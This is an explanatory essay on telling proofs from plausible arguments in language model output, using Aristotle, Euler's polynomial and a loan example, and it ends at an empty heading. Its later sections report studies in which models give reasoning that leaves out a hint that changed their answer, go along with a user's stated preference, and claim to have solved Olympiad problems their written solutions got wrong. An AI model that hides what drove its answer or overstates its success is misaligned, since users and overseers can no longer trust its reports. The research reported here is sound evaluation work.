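# Telling Proof from Plausible Argument in Language Model Output, and How Far to Trust Each

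## What separates a demonstration from a plausible argument

A demonstration is an argument whose premises are known to be true and whose every step follows necessarily. A plausible argument makes its conclusion credible without guaranteeing it. Philosophers have drawn this distinction since the fourth century BC, and mathematicians rely on it when they call a statement a conjecture, however strong the evidence, until somebody proves it. Large language models write both kinds of argument in the same fluent prose, so readers cannot tell them apart by style and need to know what makes an argument a proof.

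### Aristotle's division

In the *Topics*, Aristotle defines reasoning as an argument in which something new follows necessarily from the premises. He sorts reasoning by its starting points. Demonstration starts from premises that are true and primary, or from premises that we originally came to know through such truths. A primary truth is convincing on its own, so asking what it rests on is out of place. Dialectical reasoning starts from endoxa, opinions accepted by everyone, by most people, or by the wise. Contentious reasoning either starts from opinions that only seem to be generally accepted or reaches a conclusion that only seems to follow.

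Aristotle adds a case that fits none of these. Someone who draws a geometrical figure with lines where none could go is reasoning from assumptions that belong to geometry but are neither true nor generally held. A false lemma in an otherwise competent-looking proof is an error of this kind, and readers of machine-written mathematics will meet it more often than a debater's trick.

*Aristotle's Logic* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Aristotle, demonstrations and dialectical arguments have the same logical structure and differ in the character of their premises. For example, "Everything natural is healthy; honey is natural; so honey is healthy" is a valid deduction. Many people accept its first premise, but that premise is false, since hemlock is natural and poisonous.

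Scholars disagree about what makes an opinion an endoxon. Terence Irwin takes endoxa to be common beliefs, and Jonathan Barnes translates the word as "reputable". The Stanford entry ties them to debate by question and answer, where the questioner needs premises that a given type of opponent will accept. ICAR, a French research laboratory, describes them as resting on social authority, whether of ordinary people or of the wise. On any of these readings, an endoxon is an opinion that some group of people accepts, and it may be false.

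Aristotle asks for more in *Posterior Analytics*. The premises of a demonstration must be true, primary, immediate (no other proposition comes before them), better known than the conclusion, prior to it, and its causes. He holds that we fully know a fact only when we know its cause and know that it could not be otherwise. The newer translation in *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality* (2023) has "explanatory of the conclusions" for the last condition, which suits mathematics better than talk of causes. The Stanford entry gives Aristotle's example of thunder: sound accompanies the extinguishing of fire, fire goes out in the clouds, so a sound occurs in the clouds. The premises give a reason why it thunders, but the physics is wrong, so the example fails the condition that premises be true and is at best an argument from the opinions of the wise.

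A little later in the treatise, Aristotle shows how strict the demand for the reason why can be. He considers someone who proves separately that the angles of equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles add up to two right angles. Although these cases cover all triangles, he says this person does not yet know the property of triangles as such, because the three proofs have not tied it to being a triangle. A modern mathematician would call the theorem proved. The definition at the head of this section follows the modern practice. Knowing why has a value of its own, but an argument can guarantee its conclusion while leaving the reason obscure.

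### Forty primes and a square

The modern version of the distinction comes from the mathematician George Pólya. In *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, he calls demonstrative reasoning "safe, beyond controversy, and final" and plausible reasoning "hazardous, controversial, and provisional". He counts the physicist's inductive evidence, the lawyer's circumstantial evidence and the economist's statistics as plausible reasoning. He doesn't mean "plausible" as an insult, since he holds that all our knowledge outside mathematics and logic consists, strictly speaking, of conjectures, some of them highly reliable.

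Pólya's distinction differs slightly from Aristotle's. An argument from endoxa, or accepted opinions, can be valid but have false premises. In Pólya's cases, the premises are often beyond doubt but don't guarantee the conclusion. Both count as plausible arguments here, so a reader looking for the weakness has to check both the premises and the inference.

A polynomial that Leonhard Euler made famous shows the second kind of weakness very cleanly. Write f(n) for n² + n + 41. Then f(0) = 41, f(1) = 43, f(2) = 47, f(3) = 53, and so on to f(39) = 1601. All forty values are prime. Heffernan, Lord and MacHale (2024), in *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited*, print the whole table and trace the observation to a brief remark at the end of one of Euler's letters. Anyone who tests the values in order has forty successes and no failure by this point, and "f(n) is always prime" looks like a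 good bet. The next value is

f(40) = 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41 = 1681.

So the claim is false. The forty successes were true premises that supported the conclusion but didn't guarantee it. The line of arithmetic that refutes it is a very short demonstration. The claim also fails for infinitely many other values of n. When n = 41k, for any whole number k from 1 upwards, every term of the sum is a multiple of 41, and f(41k) = 41 × (41k² + k + 1).

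According to MathWorld's *Prime-Generating Polynomial*, Goldbach showed that no nonconstant polynomial with integer coefficients gives a prime for every integer. To a reader who knows that theorem, the forty primes are a curiosity and no evidence that the polynomial always gives a prime. An argument's plausibility, unlike its status as a proof, depends on what else the reader knows.

The same polynomial supplies a pattern with much thinner evidence that turns out to be right. Heffernan and colleagues list seven composite values, beginning f(40) = 41 × 41, f(41) = 41 × 43, f(44) = 43 × 47 and f(49) = 47 × 53. The inputs are 40 plus a square, and each value is a product of two neighbouring values of f. Does this go on for ever? Seven cases are a weaker basis than forty. But here there is an argument that covers every k at once:

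f(40 + k²) = k⁴ + 81k² + 41² = (k² + 41)² − k² = (k² − k + 41)(k² + k + 41) = f(k − 1) × f(k).

No later value can contradict this, but the exact wording of the claim matters. Both factors are prime in the listed cases and in every case up to k = 39. At k = 40 the value is 1601 × 41², so it would be false to claim that every value is "a product of two primes".

Mathematicians need both kinds of reasoning. Pólya argued that people find theorems, and ideas for proving them, by guessing. *Is it plausible* (2012), a mathematician's essay on his theme, lists analogy, computation and special cases as ways of guessing and warns that they may mislead us. It is good practice to label a guess as a guess. Heffernan and colleagues searched by computer for values of f that are fifth, seventh, ninth or eleventh powers, found none for n up to a million, and stated "never an odd power greater than 3" as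 a conjecture.

### Informal and formal proof

The chain of equations for f(40 + k²) is an informal proof, meaning one in ordinary language that leaves routine steps to the reader. It leaves out the multiplication of the brackets and the fact that both factors are at least 41, which is needed to conclude that the product is composite. Nearly all published mathematics takes this form. A formal proof is written in an exact language, with every step included so that a program can check it. People write and check formal proofs in proof assistants such as Lean.

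Formal proof also descends from Aristotle's idea of demonstration. Corcoran's *Aristotle's Demonstrative Logic* describes a demonstration as an extended argument that begins from premises known to be true and shows by evident steps that the conclusion follows from them. Corcoran follows the logician Alfred Tarski in treating modern formal proof as a refinement of this. One benefit of the refinement is that it guards against what Corcoran calls premise smuggling, where the arguer relies partway through on something that is obvious from the subject matter but isn't contained in any premise. This is easy to miss in an informal proof because the argument has gaps, whereas a formal proof must state every assumption in writing.

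Whether an argument is formal is a separate question from whether it is demonstrative or only plausible. An informal proof is a demonstration if all the steps it omits are valid. If any of them is invalid, the text is not a proof, even if it looks like one.

### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in stages, beginning with an enormous body of human text, including books, web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every possible next token. During training, the computer works through the whole collection, comparing these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusting the parameters to make that token slightly more probable.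 To produce text, the software picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Pre-training, the first stage of training, does not check whether the text is true. A sentence that thousands of people have copied influences the model more than a correction that appeared once.

The next stage is post-training. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's article on the international report of that name, relays the report's finding that improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage. Developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. For many tasks, the reward reflects people's preferences between answers, either given directly or predicted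 by a model trained on people's choices.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that in mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a solution verifier, which tests whether the solution is correct, instead of a model of human preferences. For code, the verifier runs test cases. One reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that made the method widely known, used one reward for the right answer and another for the right format. R1-Zero, a version DeepSeek trained with only rewards of this kind, mixed languages in its answers, so the developers added later stages of fine-tuning and preference training to fix its prose.

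Part of the reward in this checking comes from a program that runs a fixed test, and part from a model's judgement that two expressions agree. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, but uses another language model to check science and mathematics. There, the model-based checker did better than a standard rule-based one by 2.0% on average. A simple rule may fail to match a correct answer to the reference because a formula can take many equivalent forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters most where answers are hard to verify.

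### Does a language model produce endoxa?

Pre-training alone makes the description attractive, because a system that continues text as people would tends to write what people accept. Its training text ranges from popular forums to the scientific literature, which is similar to Aristotle's range from the many to the wise. Preference training also fits the description, especially on the Stanford entry's reading, because it rewards what a certain type of judge is ready to accept.

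The fit is still imperfect. Human text includes proofs, and a system that correctly continues one of Euclid's proofs has written a demonstration, whatever process produced it. A model can also cite a theorem that does not exist. An argument that starts from such a theorem is closer to Aristotle's contentious reasoning, because its premise only sounds like something people accept.

Training against checkable answers further weakens the description "produces endoxa". If most people believed that f(40) was prime, a program that tests divisibility would still reward the answer "composite", and training would move the model away from the common opinion. But checking only the final answer does not test the argument for it. If the question is whether f(40) is prime, "No, because 40 is even" earns the full reward. The reason is worthless, since 2 is also even and f(2) = 47 is prime. "Produces endoxa"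 therefore describes a tendency of the training, stronger in some subjects than in others, and is not enough to determine what kind of argument a particular text contains.

Kakas (2025), in *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI*, argues that artificial intelligence should be founded on dialectical argument rather than demonstrative necessity, because real problems seldom allow certainty. He may be right about how to design such systems, but his thesis doesn't address whether a particular proof written by a model is valid.

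### The argument, its writer and its reader

Whether an argument is a demonstration depends on its premises and steps, so a reader has to examine those, regardless of who or what wrote it. The factorisation of f(40 + k²) is equally sound in a journal, in the notebook of a student who copied it without understanding it, and in the output of a language model.

Aristotle requires premises that are "better known" than the conclusion, and Corcoran requires premises that are known to be true. One could object that a language model can't meet these requirements because it may not know anything. But Aristotle distinguishes what is better known to us from what is better known in the order of being, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that his definition uses the latter. Corcoran's requirement is harder to satisfy, but it doesn't say that the writer must be the one who knows the premises.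 If mathematicians have established them, a text that uses them correctly can give its reader knowledge even if its source had none.

Whether the writer reasoned is a separate question. University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* reports that some philosophers apply Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", meaning statements made without concern for whether they are true, to language models. If they are right, that is a good reason not to accept a premise on the model's word alone, but it is no reason to reject a step that one can check. Likewise, an author's sincerity and care do not guarantee that a step is valid.

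Whether the reader knows the argument to be sound is a separate question. Corcoran insists that nobody can demonstrate a conclusion for someone else, because each person has to follow the deduction and see that it holds. He also remarks that Aristotle seems to have ignored the problem of finding a criterion for recognising demonstrations. Aristotle did acknowledge, however, that "it is hard to be sure whether one knows or not". The argument about f(40 + k²) is a demonstration, but a reader who cannot yet follow the algebra has only somebody's word for that.

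## Sorting the argument and testing whether its steps carry the conclusion

### The sorting procedure

To sort an argument, a reader first writes down the exact conclusion, with its quantities and conditions, and lists the premises, including any that the text relies on without stating. The reader then labels each premise. A premise is proved if somebody has demonstrated it, computed if it comes from a calculation that anyone can repeat, observed if somebody looked or measured, and cited if the text takes it from a source. If its only support is that people generally believe it, it is accepted, and belongs with Aristotle's endoxa. Next, the reader marks each step as deductive or not. A step is deductive if its conclusion could not be false while its premises are true. Beside every item, the reader notes the check that would settle it.

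Suppose a borrower owes 10,000 and asks a model whether to refinance, which means taking out a new loan to pay off the old one. In the model's answer, the current loan's 12% annual rate, charged monthly, amounts to 12.68% a year, a rate of 11% is available elsewhere, and the borrower should therefore refinance.

The figure of 12.68% comes from compounding. By convention, 12% a year charged monthly means 1% a month. If the lender adds unpaid interest to the debt, each month multiplies the debt by 1.01. Repeated squaring gives 1.01² = 1.0201, then 1.01⁴ = 1.040604 and 1.01⁸ = 1.082857, and the product of the last two is

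1.01¹² = 1.126825,

which is an increase of 12.68%. This is a demonstration, but it has a premise that the model left out. A borrower who pays the interest every month owes no interest on interest, and pays 1,200 over the year instead of 1,268.25.

No calculation can establish that a lender offers 11%, because that is a fact about the market. The two rates also may not be comparable, since 12.68% includes compounding and 11% may not. If the new lender also compounds interest monthly, a quoted rate of 11% is an effective annual rate of 11.57%.

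The last step, "Therefore refinance", is the weak one because it depends on the rule that one should move to the lower rate. Most people accept that rule, but it ignores fees. If the borrower pays nothing until the end of the year, the old loan costs 1,268.25 and the new one 1,157.19, a saving of 111.06. An early repayment charge of 150 would turn that saving into a loss.

| Item | Label | What would settle it |
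|---|---|---|
| Interest is 1% a month, and the lender adds it to the debt | Cited, from the contract | Reading the contract |
| 1.01¹² = 1.1268 | Computed | Repeating the multiplication |
| 11% is on offer | Observed or cited | A written offer to this borrower |
| One should move to the lower rate | Merely accepted | Adding up all costs, fees included |
| From the monthly rate to 12.68% a year | Deductive step | Following the algebra |
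| From the two rates to "refinance" | Not deductive | Finding a case where the rates hold and switching loses money |

Sorting also shows how to repair the argument. If this borrower can get 11% charged monthly on otherwise identical terms, and the fees, payable at the end of the year, come to less than 111.06, then refinancing saves money over the year. This version is a demonstration, and only the offer, the terms and the fees are left to look up.

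Models can help somewhat in finding unstated premises, but they don't reliably act on what they find. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on questions that lacked a premise needed for a solution. Most of the models wrote very early in their working that the question might have no solution. They then went over the question and its definitions repeatedly, and declined to answer in only a small proportion of cases. So it is worth asking a model separately what information a solution requires, and searching its working for doubts that the answer leaves out.

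A premise labeled "cited" also needs checking. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that, when models evaluate sources, they respond to the language of sound method but not to whether the numbers are possible. When the researchers replaced valid statistics with impossible ones, the measured response changed by at most 0.03, and letting the models reason first did not help. Even if a model says a source is rigorous, the reader therefore has to open it and check the figures.

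### Judging a step without its subject matter

Deciding whether a step is deductive is hard because people judge the conclusion when they mean to judge the step. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives two invalid arguments with the same form. The first is that all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. The second is that all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. People often call the first argument valid, but far fewer accept the second.

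Replacing the terms with letters gives the argument's form: all A are B, some B are C, so some A are C. If A is cats, B is animals and C is dogs, both premises are true, but the conclusion that some cats are dogs is false. One such case is enough to show that true premises in this form don't guarantee a true conclusion.

Psychologists call it a content effect when subject matter influences such judgements. In an earlier experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time if they found the conclusion believable. To see whether models do the same, the researchers wrote new problems and gave them to people and to language models of the time, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In the easiest task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", content made no significant difference to accuracy. In the syllogism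 task, people and all the models did better when belief and logic agreed, and the most common error was to call an argument valid because its conclusion was believable.

The last task was a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Several of the models showed this content effect too, and were significantly more accurate with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. In an older study, even academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the arbitrary version.

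Those models are now history, but the problem was still alive enough in 2026 to be the subject of a research competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11. According to **FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026)*, its 960 syllogisms fall into four balanced groups, valid and invalid, believable and unbelievable. The organisers scored each system by

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE is the size of the content effect. A content effect of 1 already divides the accuracy by 1.69, and one of 10 divides it by 3.40. The formula is so steep near zero that a low score may reflect a small bias in an otherwise accurate system.

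Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably stop it from confusing plausibility with validity. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) told models to ignore the meaning and plausibility of the statements and to work through each syllogism before judging it. The written reasoning often had the same bias as a direct answer. In one example, the model relied on the fact that birds are obviously not cows, which has no bearing on validity.

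Competitors did better by removing the subject matter, much as the letters A, B and C do. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reduced each argument to its logical form and used a fixed procedure to test whether it was valid, which substantially reduced the content effect. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) had a model translate the sentences into logical formulas and passed them to Prover9, a program that searches for proofs. Prover9 also found irrelevant premises by checking which ones made no difference to validity. A reader can do this by hand by crossing out a premise and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

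### Changing the names and numbers

The reader won't be able to check some items on the list, and for those it matters how the model arrives at its answers. One way to test this is to change details of a problem that don't affect the method of solution. A model that follows the method should do equally well on every version, while one that has memorised the answer to a familiar problem will do worse on the new versions.

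*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tried them on 25 models. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, got 87% of the original 100 right but averaged 79.1% on the new versions, with more than 12 points between its best and worst sets of questions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the upper end of the range of scores on the new ones, which suggests that some of the originals were in the training text.

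The scores of the strongest models of the day changed little. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, and its early reasoning model o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the declines statistically significant, but they concede that they would not be under the assumptions of one group of critics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) adds that changing the numbers in a problem also changes its mathematical constraints, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model had memorised the original.

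Lengthening the problems separated the models more clearly. One problem asks for the price of an hour-long phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. Adding a further reduction to $0.30 after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 changes it to $18. With two such additions, the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview scored 94.0%, slightly above its result without them. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that models copy the reasoning steps in their training data and do no genuine logical reasoning. This fits Gemma's decline much better than it fits o1-preview's results.

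### Adding a clause that should make no difference

Their strongest evidence came from another set of problems, GSM-NoOp, in which each question contains a statement that sounds relevant but isn't. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

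The strong models' scores also fell this time, from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview. One of the worked failures is a problem about a shopping bill for 24 erasers at $6.75, ten notebooks at $11 and a ream of paper at $19, with the remark that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off every price and got $261.90. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would have passed the answer, because each multiplication was correct, but a reader who listed the premises would have asked why a current bill used last year's prices.

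Part of the effect may come from the questions. Pupils learn to expect that every number in a word problem has a purpose, and a few of the added clauses could make a solver reread the question. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but it is odd to include a condition that doesn't affect the question. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, gives an older example of the test, in which Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The distracting clause says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. A solver might well be distracted by working out that he was 12 then and 14 when Claire was born.

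The ambiguity can't explain the kiwi example, though, and researchers still treat the failure as real. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) starts from that failure and looks for the parts of a model responsible for it. The percentages are for models from 2024 and are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail this way.

The borrower can run these tests on the loan. Changing the lender's name, or mentioning that its office has a new sign, should not change the advice. Raising the new rate to 13%, or adding a 150 repayment charge, should reverse it. If the advice is still to refinance, it did not depend on the rates the model quoted. If the advice reverses, it depends on the rates and fees, but the borrower still has to find out what the actual rates and fees are.

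### Adding more steps

Changing a problem's length tests whether a model can keep applying a correct method. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size and used a program to check every move. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

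Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but at around eight disks the accuracy of the reasoning models fell towards zero. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard for them, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the complete algorithm in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out, made no meaningful difference.

Some decline is unavoidable when a single wrong move spoils a solution. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to the paper, points out that if each piece of output is right with probability p, independently of the others, all T pieces are right with probability p to the power T. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would finish eight disks 77% of the time and ten disks 36% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) makes the same point about an error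 rate of one in a thousand, and reports a method that completed a task of over a million steps.

But a constant rate of slips doesn't fit the puzzle results. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. At one slip every fifty moves, only about half of the 31-move solutions would be free of error, but nearly all of them were. The chance of a slip per move must have been higher in the larger puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 pick its words without randomness, and it still failed with eight disks.

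Lawsen's other objections had mixed success. In one puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study had marked models as failing those cases. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases in a revised version and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, where eleven crossings are enough. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting their answers short to save space. Several models wrote a correct program for solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when asked for one instead of a list of moves, though Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics.

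Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They removed length as an obstacle by asking for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. On river crossings that have a solution, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three people, so length was a poor guide to difficulty. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) shuffled the disk labels to rule out memorised solutions and supplied a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy again collapsed over long runs.

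A long list of moves or cases written out by a model should not be sorted as computed until a program has checked it. A program written by the model is easier to check, because the reader can run it and test the result. *LEAD* (2026) suggests another precaution. It has models write down the position after every move, so that a checker can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks.

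### Planting a hint

All these tests change the problem and measure how the answer responds. They don't show whether the model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. To test faithfulness, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that favours one answer, and keep the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer.

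The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. It used six kinds of hint, according to the review *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Later papers give different figures for its results. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models admitted relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, while *Lie to Me* (2026) gives 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The lower figure can't be the overall rate for every model in the study, but by either figure the models usually didn't admit relying on the hint.

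When *Lie to Me* repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 in 2026, the rate was 74.8%. Its hints were more explicit, its standard for an admission was looser, and the model itself may have changed. The rate evidently depends a good deal on the method of measurement. Even so, about a quarter of the answers that the hint had changed came with reasoning that never mentioned it. Many products show users only the final answer, so it also matters where the admission appears. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about this gap between the thinking text and the answer.

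People sometimes hint at the answer they want without meaning to. A borrower who writes "I'm inclined to refinance, does that make sense?" has revealed a preference, and the model may agree because of it but give interest rates as the reason. It is safer to ask without stating a preference, or to ask twice, stating opposite preferences.

Models also reason unfaithfully when the prompt contains no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for solutions containing a plainly illogical step that the model presented as if it followed. Human checkers confirmed such a step in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions to 13 of 69 questions without extended thinking, and 5 of 114 with it. When asked about its own solutions in a separate session, the model without extended thinking flagged all 13, which suggests that it could recognise the errors. It also flagged 40 others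 that the checkers had not confirmed.

### Planting an error in the reasoning

A related method is to insert a mistake partway through a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) found that a planted mathematical error lowered accuracy by 18% on average, with large differences between models. The older GPT-4o-mini lost 25 points in one setting and 20 in another, while GPT-5.2 lost 7 and 8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 1 point in the first setting and lost 2 in the second. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) inserted wrong facts at different points in the mathematical reasoning of Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, and the model's robustness score stayed between 0.933 and 0.943 out of 1 at every insertion point.

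High robustness is useful to someone who wants the right answer, but it leaves unclear whether the answer came from the written steps. The model may have corrected the error, or reached the answer by a route that the text doesn't record, in which case a correct line would have had as little influence as a wrong one.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that a problem's difficulty affects how much the written reasoning drives the answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes a study in which the written reasoning had more influence on problems that needed more computation and in models tuned for reasoning. This evidence suggests that the reasons given for routine advice, such as whether to refinance, are less likely to have driven the answer than the working shown for a hard calculation.

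### From an unreliable reasoner to a bad argument

Where a reader can check the text, as with the factorisation of f(40 + k²), a language model's argument can be a proof even if the model doesn't reason reliably. Whether models really reason is disputed, but the answer doesn't change whether a given argument is a proof. Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models they tested were matching patterns, while *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating human reasoning step by step is a kind of reasoning.

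Unfaithfulness doesn't invalidate a proof either. If a model found its answer by following a hint and then wrote a valid proof of it, the proof still establishes the answer, even though it poorly describes how the model reached it.

Lawsen's reply to the Apple paper illustrates how readers can find out whether a claim is sound without knowing if it came from a person or a model. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with "doing the bulk of the writing". The reply's claim that some river crossings were impossible rested on a known theorem, and Shojaee and colleagues withdrew those cases. An early version also contained a bad assumption about how much text the models produce, and readers had it corrected. Both claims had come from people, since Lawsen had spotted the impossible crossings and a human commenter had supplied the bad assumption.

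The inference is strong where the reader has to take the model's word. Shojaee and colleagues print part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working on a river crossing with two pairs. The first actor and agent cross, and the agent rows back alone. Then the second pair crosses, which leaves the first actor on the far bank with somebody else's agent. The model concludes that no actor was ever in that position. A reader who follows the three crossings can see that this is false. If the puzzle had taken a thousand crossings, or the model had written only "I checked every case", the reader could have relied only on the model's record. The same is true of a theorem the reader can't look up, a step marked "clearly" that the reader can't fill in, or an 11% offer that the model reports finding.

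For such items, the right evidence is how reliable the same model has been on similar work, because that helps us judge how probable the unchecked claim is. A low success rate is a reason to withhold belief from the conclusion until somebody has checked it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

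## Checking a proof written in ordinary language

### The reading procedure

A reader checking a claimed proof does better to start with the statement, go straight to the hardest step, and come back to the rest afterwards. Most lines in most proofs are routine, so giving every line the same attention is a poor way to find an error.

The first thing to check is the statement being proved, because a valid proof can prove something other than what was asked. If the question asks for every solution, the proof must show both that the given number works and that no other number does. A condition introduced partway through, such as "let n be odd", limits the conclusion to odd numbers unless the text deals with even numbers later.

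The reader can find the difficult step by changing a condition so that the claim becomes false, then checking which line of the proof fails. If no line fails, the original proof is wrong, because the same argument would prove a false claim.

Euler's polynomial supplies a short example. The question is for which whole numbers n, from 0 upwards, n² + n + 41 is a perfect square. Suppose a model answers:

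> The value is larger than n², so if it is a square it is at least (n + 1)². Clearly it is smaller than (n + 2)². The only square left is (n + 1)², and n² + n + 41 = n² + 2n + 1 gives n = 40. So 40 is the only solution.

The last sentence does answer the question. That 40 works is already clear from the earlier calculation of f(40). The hard part is ruling out every other number, and that rests on the sentence beginning "Clearly". At n = 0 the value is 41 and (n + 2)² is 4, so the sentence is false. Subtracting shows how far the trouble extends:

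(n + 2)² − (n² + n + 41) = 3n − 37,

which is positive only from n = 13 onwards. The model has proved that no number from 13 upwards works except 40, and has left out the numbers from 0 to 12. Euler's forty primes close the gap, because they include the values for all thirteen of these numbers and no prime is a square.

Testing n = 40 or n = 100 would have revealed nothing. The useful cases to test are extreme or special ones, such as zero, one, the smallest value allowed, two equal quantities, or a triangle flattened into a line. These are also usually the quickest to work out.

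Cited theorems need the same suspicion. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a to the power p − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by p. A proof that applies it with p = 9 is mistaken because 9 isn't prime, and 2⁸ = 256 leaves remainder 4 on division by 9. A theorem's conclusion may also be weaker than the proof needs. Goldbach's theorem guarantees only that a polynomial like Euler's fails to give a prime at least once, so a proof that cites it for infinitely many failures needs a further argument.

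Some citations are to papers that don't exist. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports an audit of biomedical papers in which about one paper in 277 from the first weeks of 2026 had such a citation, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The rate in mathematics may be different, but a reader checking a proof can open each reference to see whether it exists.

Phrases such as "clearly", "it is easy to see", "by a standard argument" and "the other cases are similar" are harmless at routine steps, but at the difficult step they are a reason to stop and write out the missing lines. If the reader can't supply those lines, the step remains unchecked, however confident the wording.

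### Why a right answer does not show a right proof

Someone marking only the final answer would have given the model full marks for "40", even though it reached that correct answer by unsound reasoning. If 41 is changed to 43, the same argument would lead to the conclusion that 42 is the only solution, yet n = 2 gives 49 and n = 13 gives 225, both squares.

Final-answer scores can therefore make a model look much better at proof than it is. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, before solutions could have entered the training text. Human experts marked the full written solutions. Leading models of the time did well in competitions that ask only for a number, but on these problems Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 25% of the available points, and every other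 model scored below 5%.

The graders sorted the errors into four kinds: fallacies or unjustified leaps in logic, assumptions that were unproved or false, strategies that were wrong from the start, and mistakes in algebra or arithmetic. They also saw models dismiss crucial steps as trivial and extend a pattern from a few small cases to all cases, as if Euler's forty primes proved that his formula always gives primes. The models usually claimed to have solved the problem despite these errors, so their confidence didn't help identify the good solutions.

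### Who did the marking

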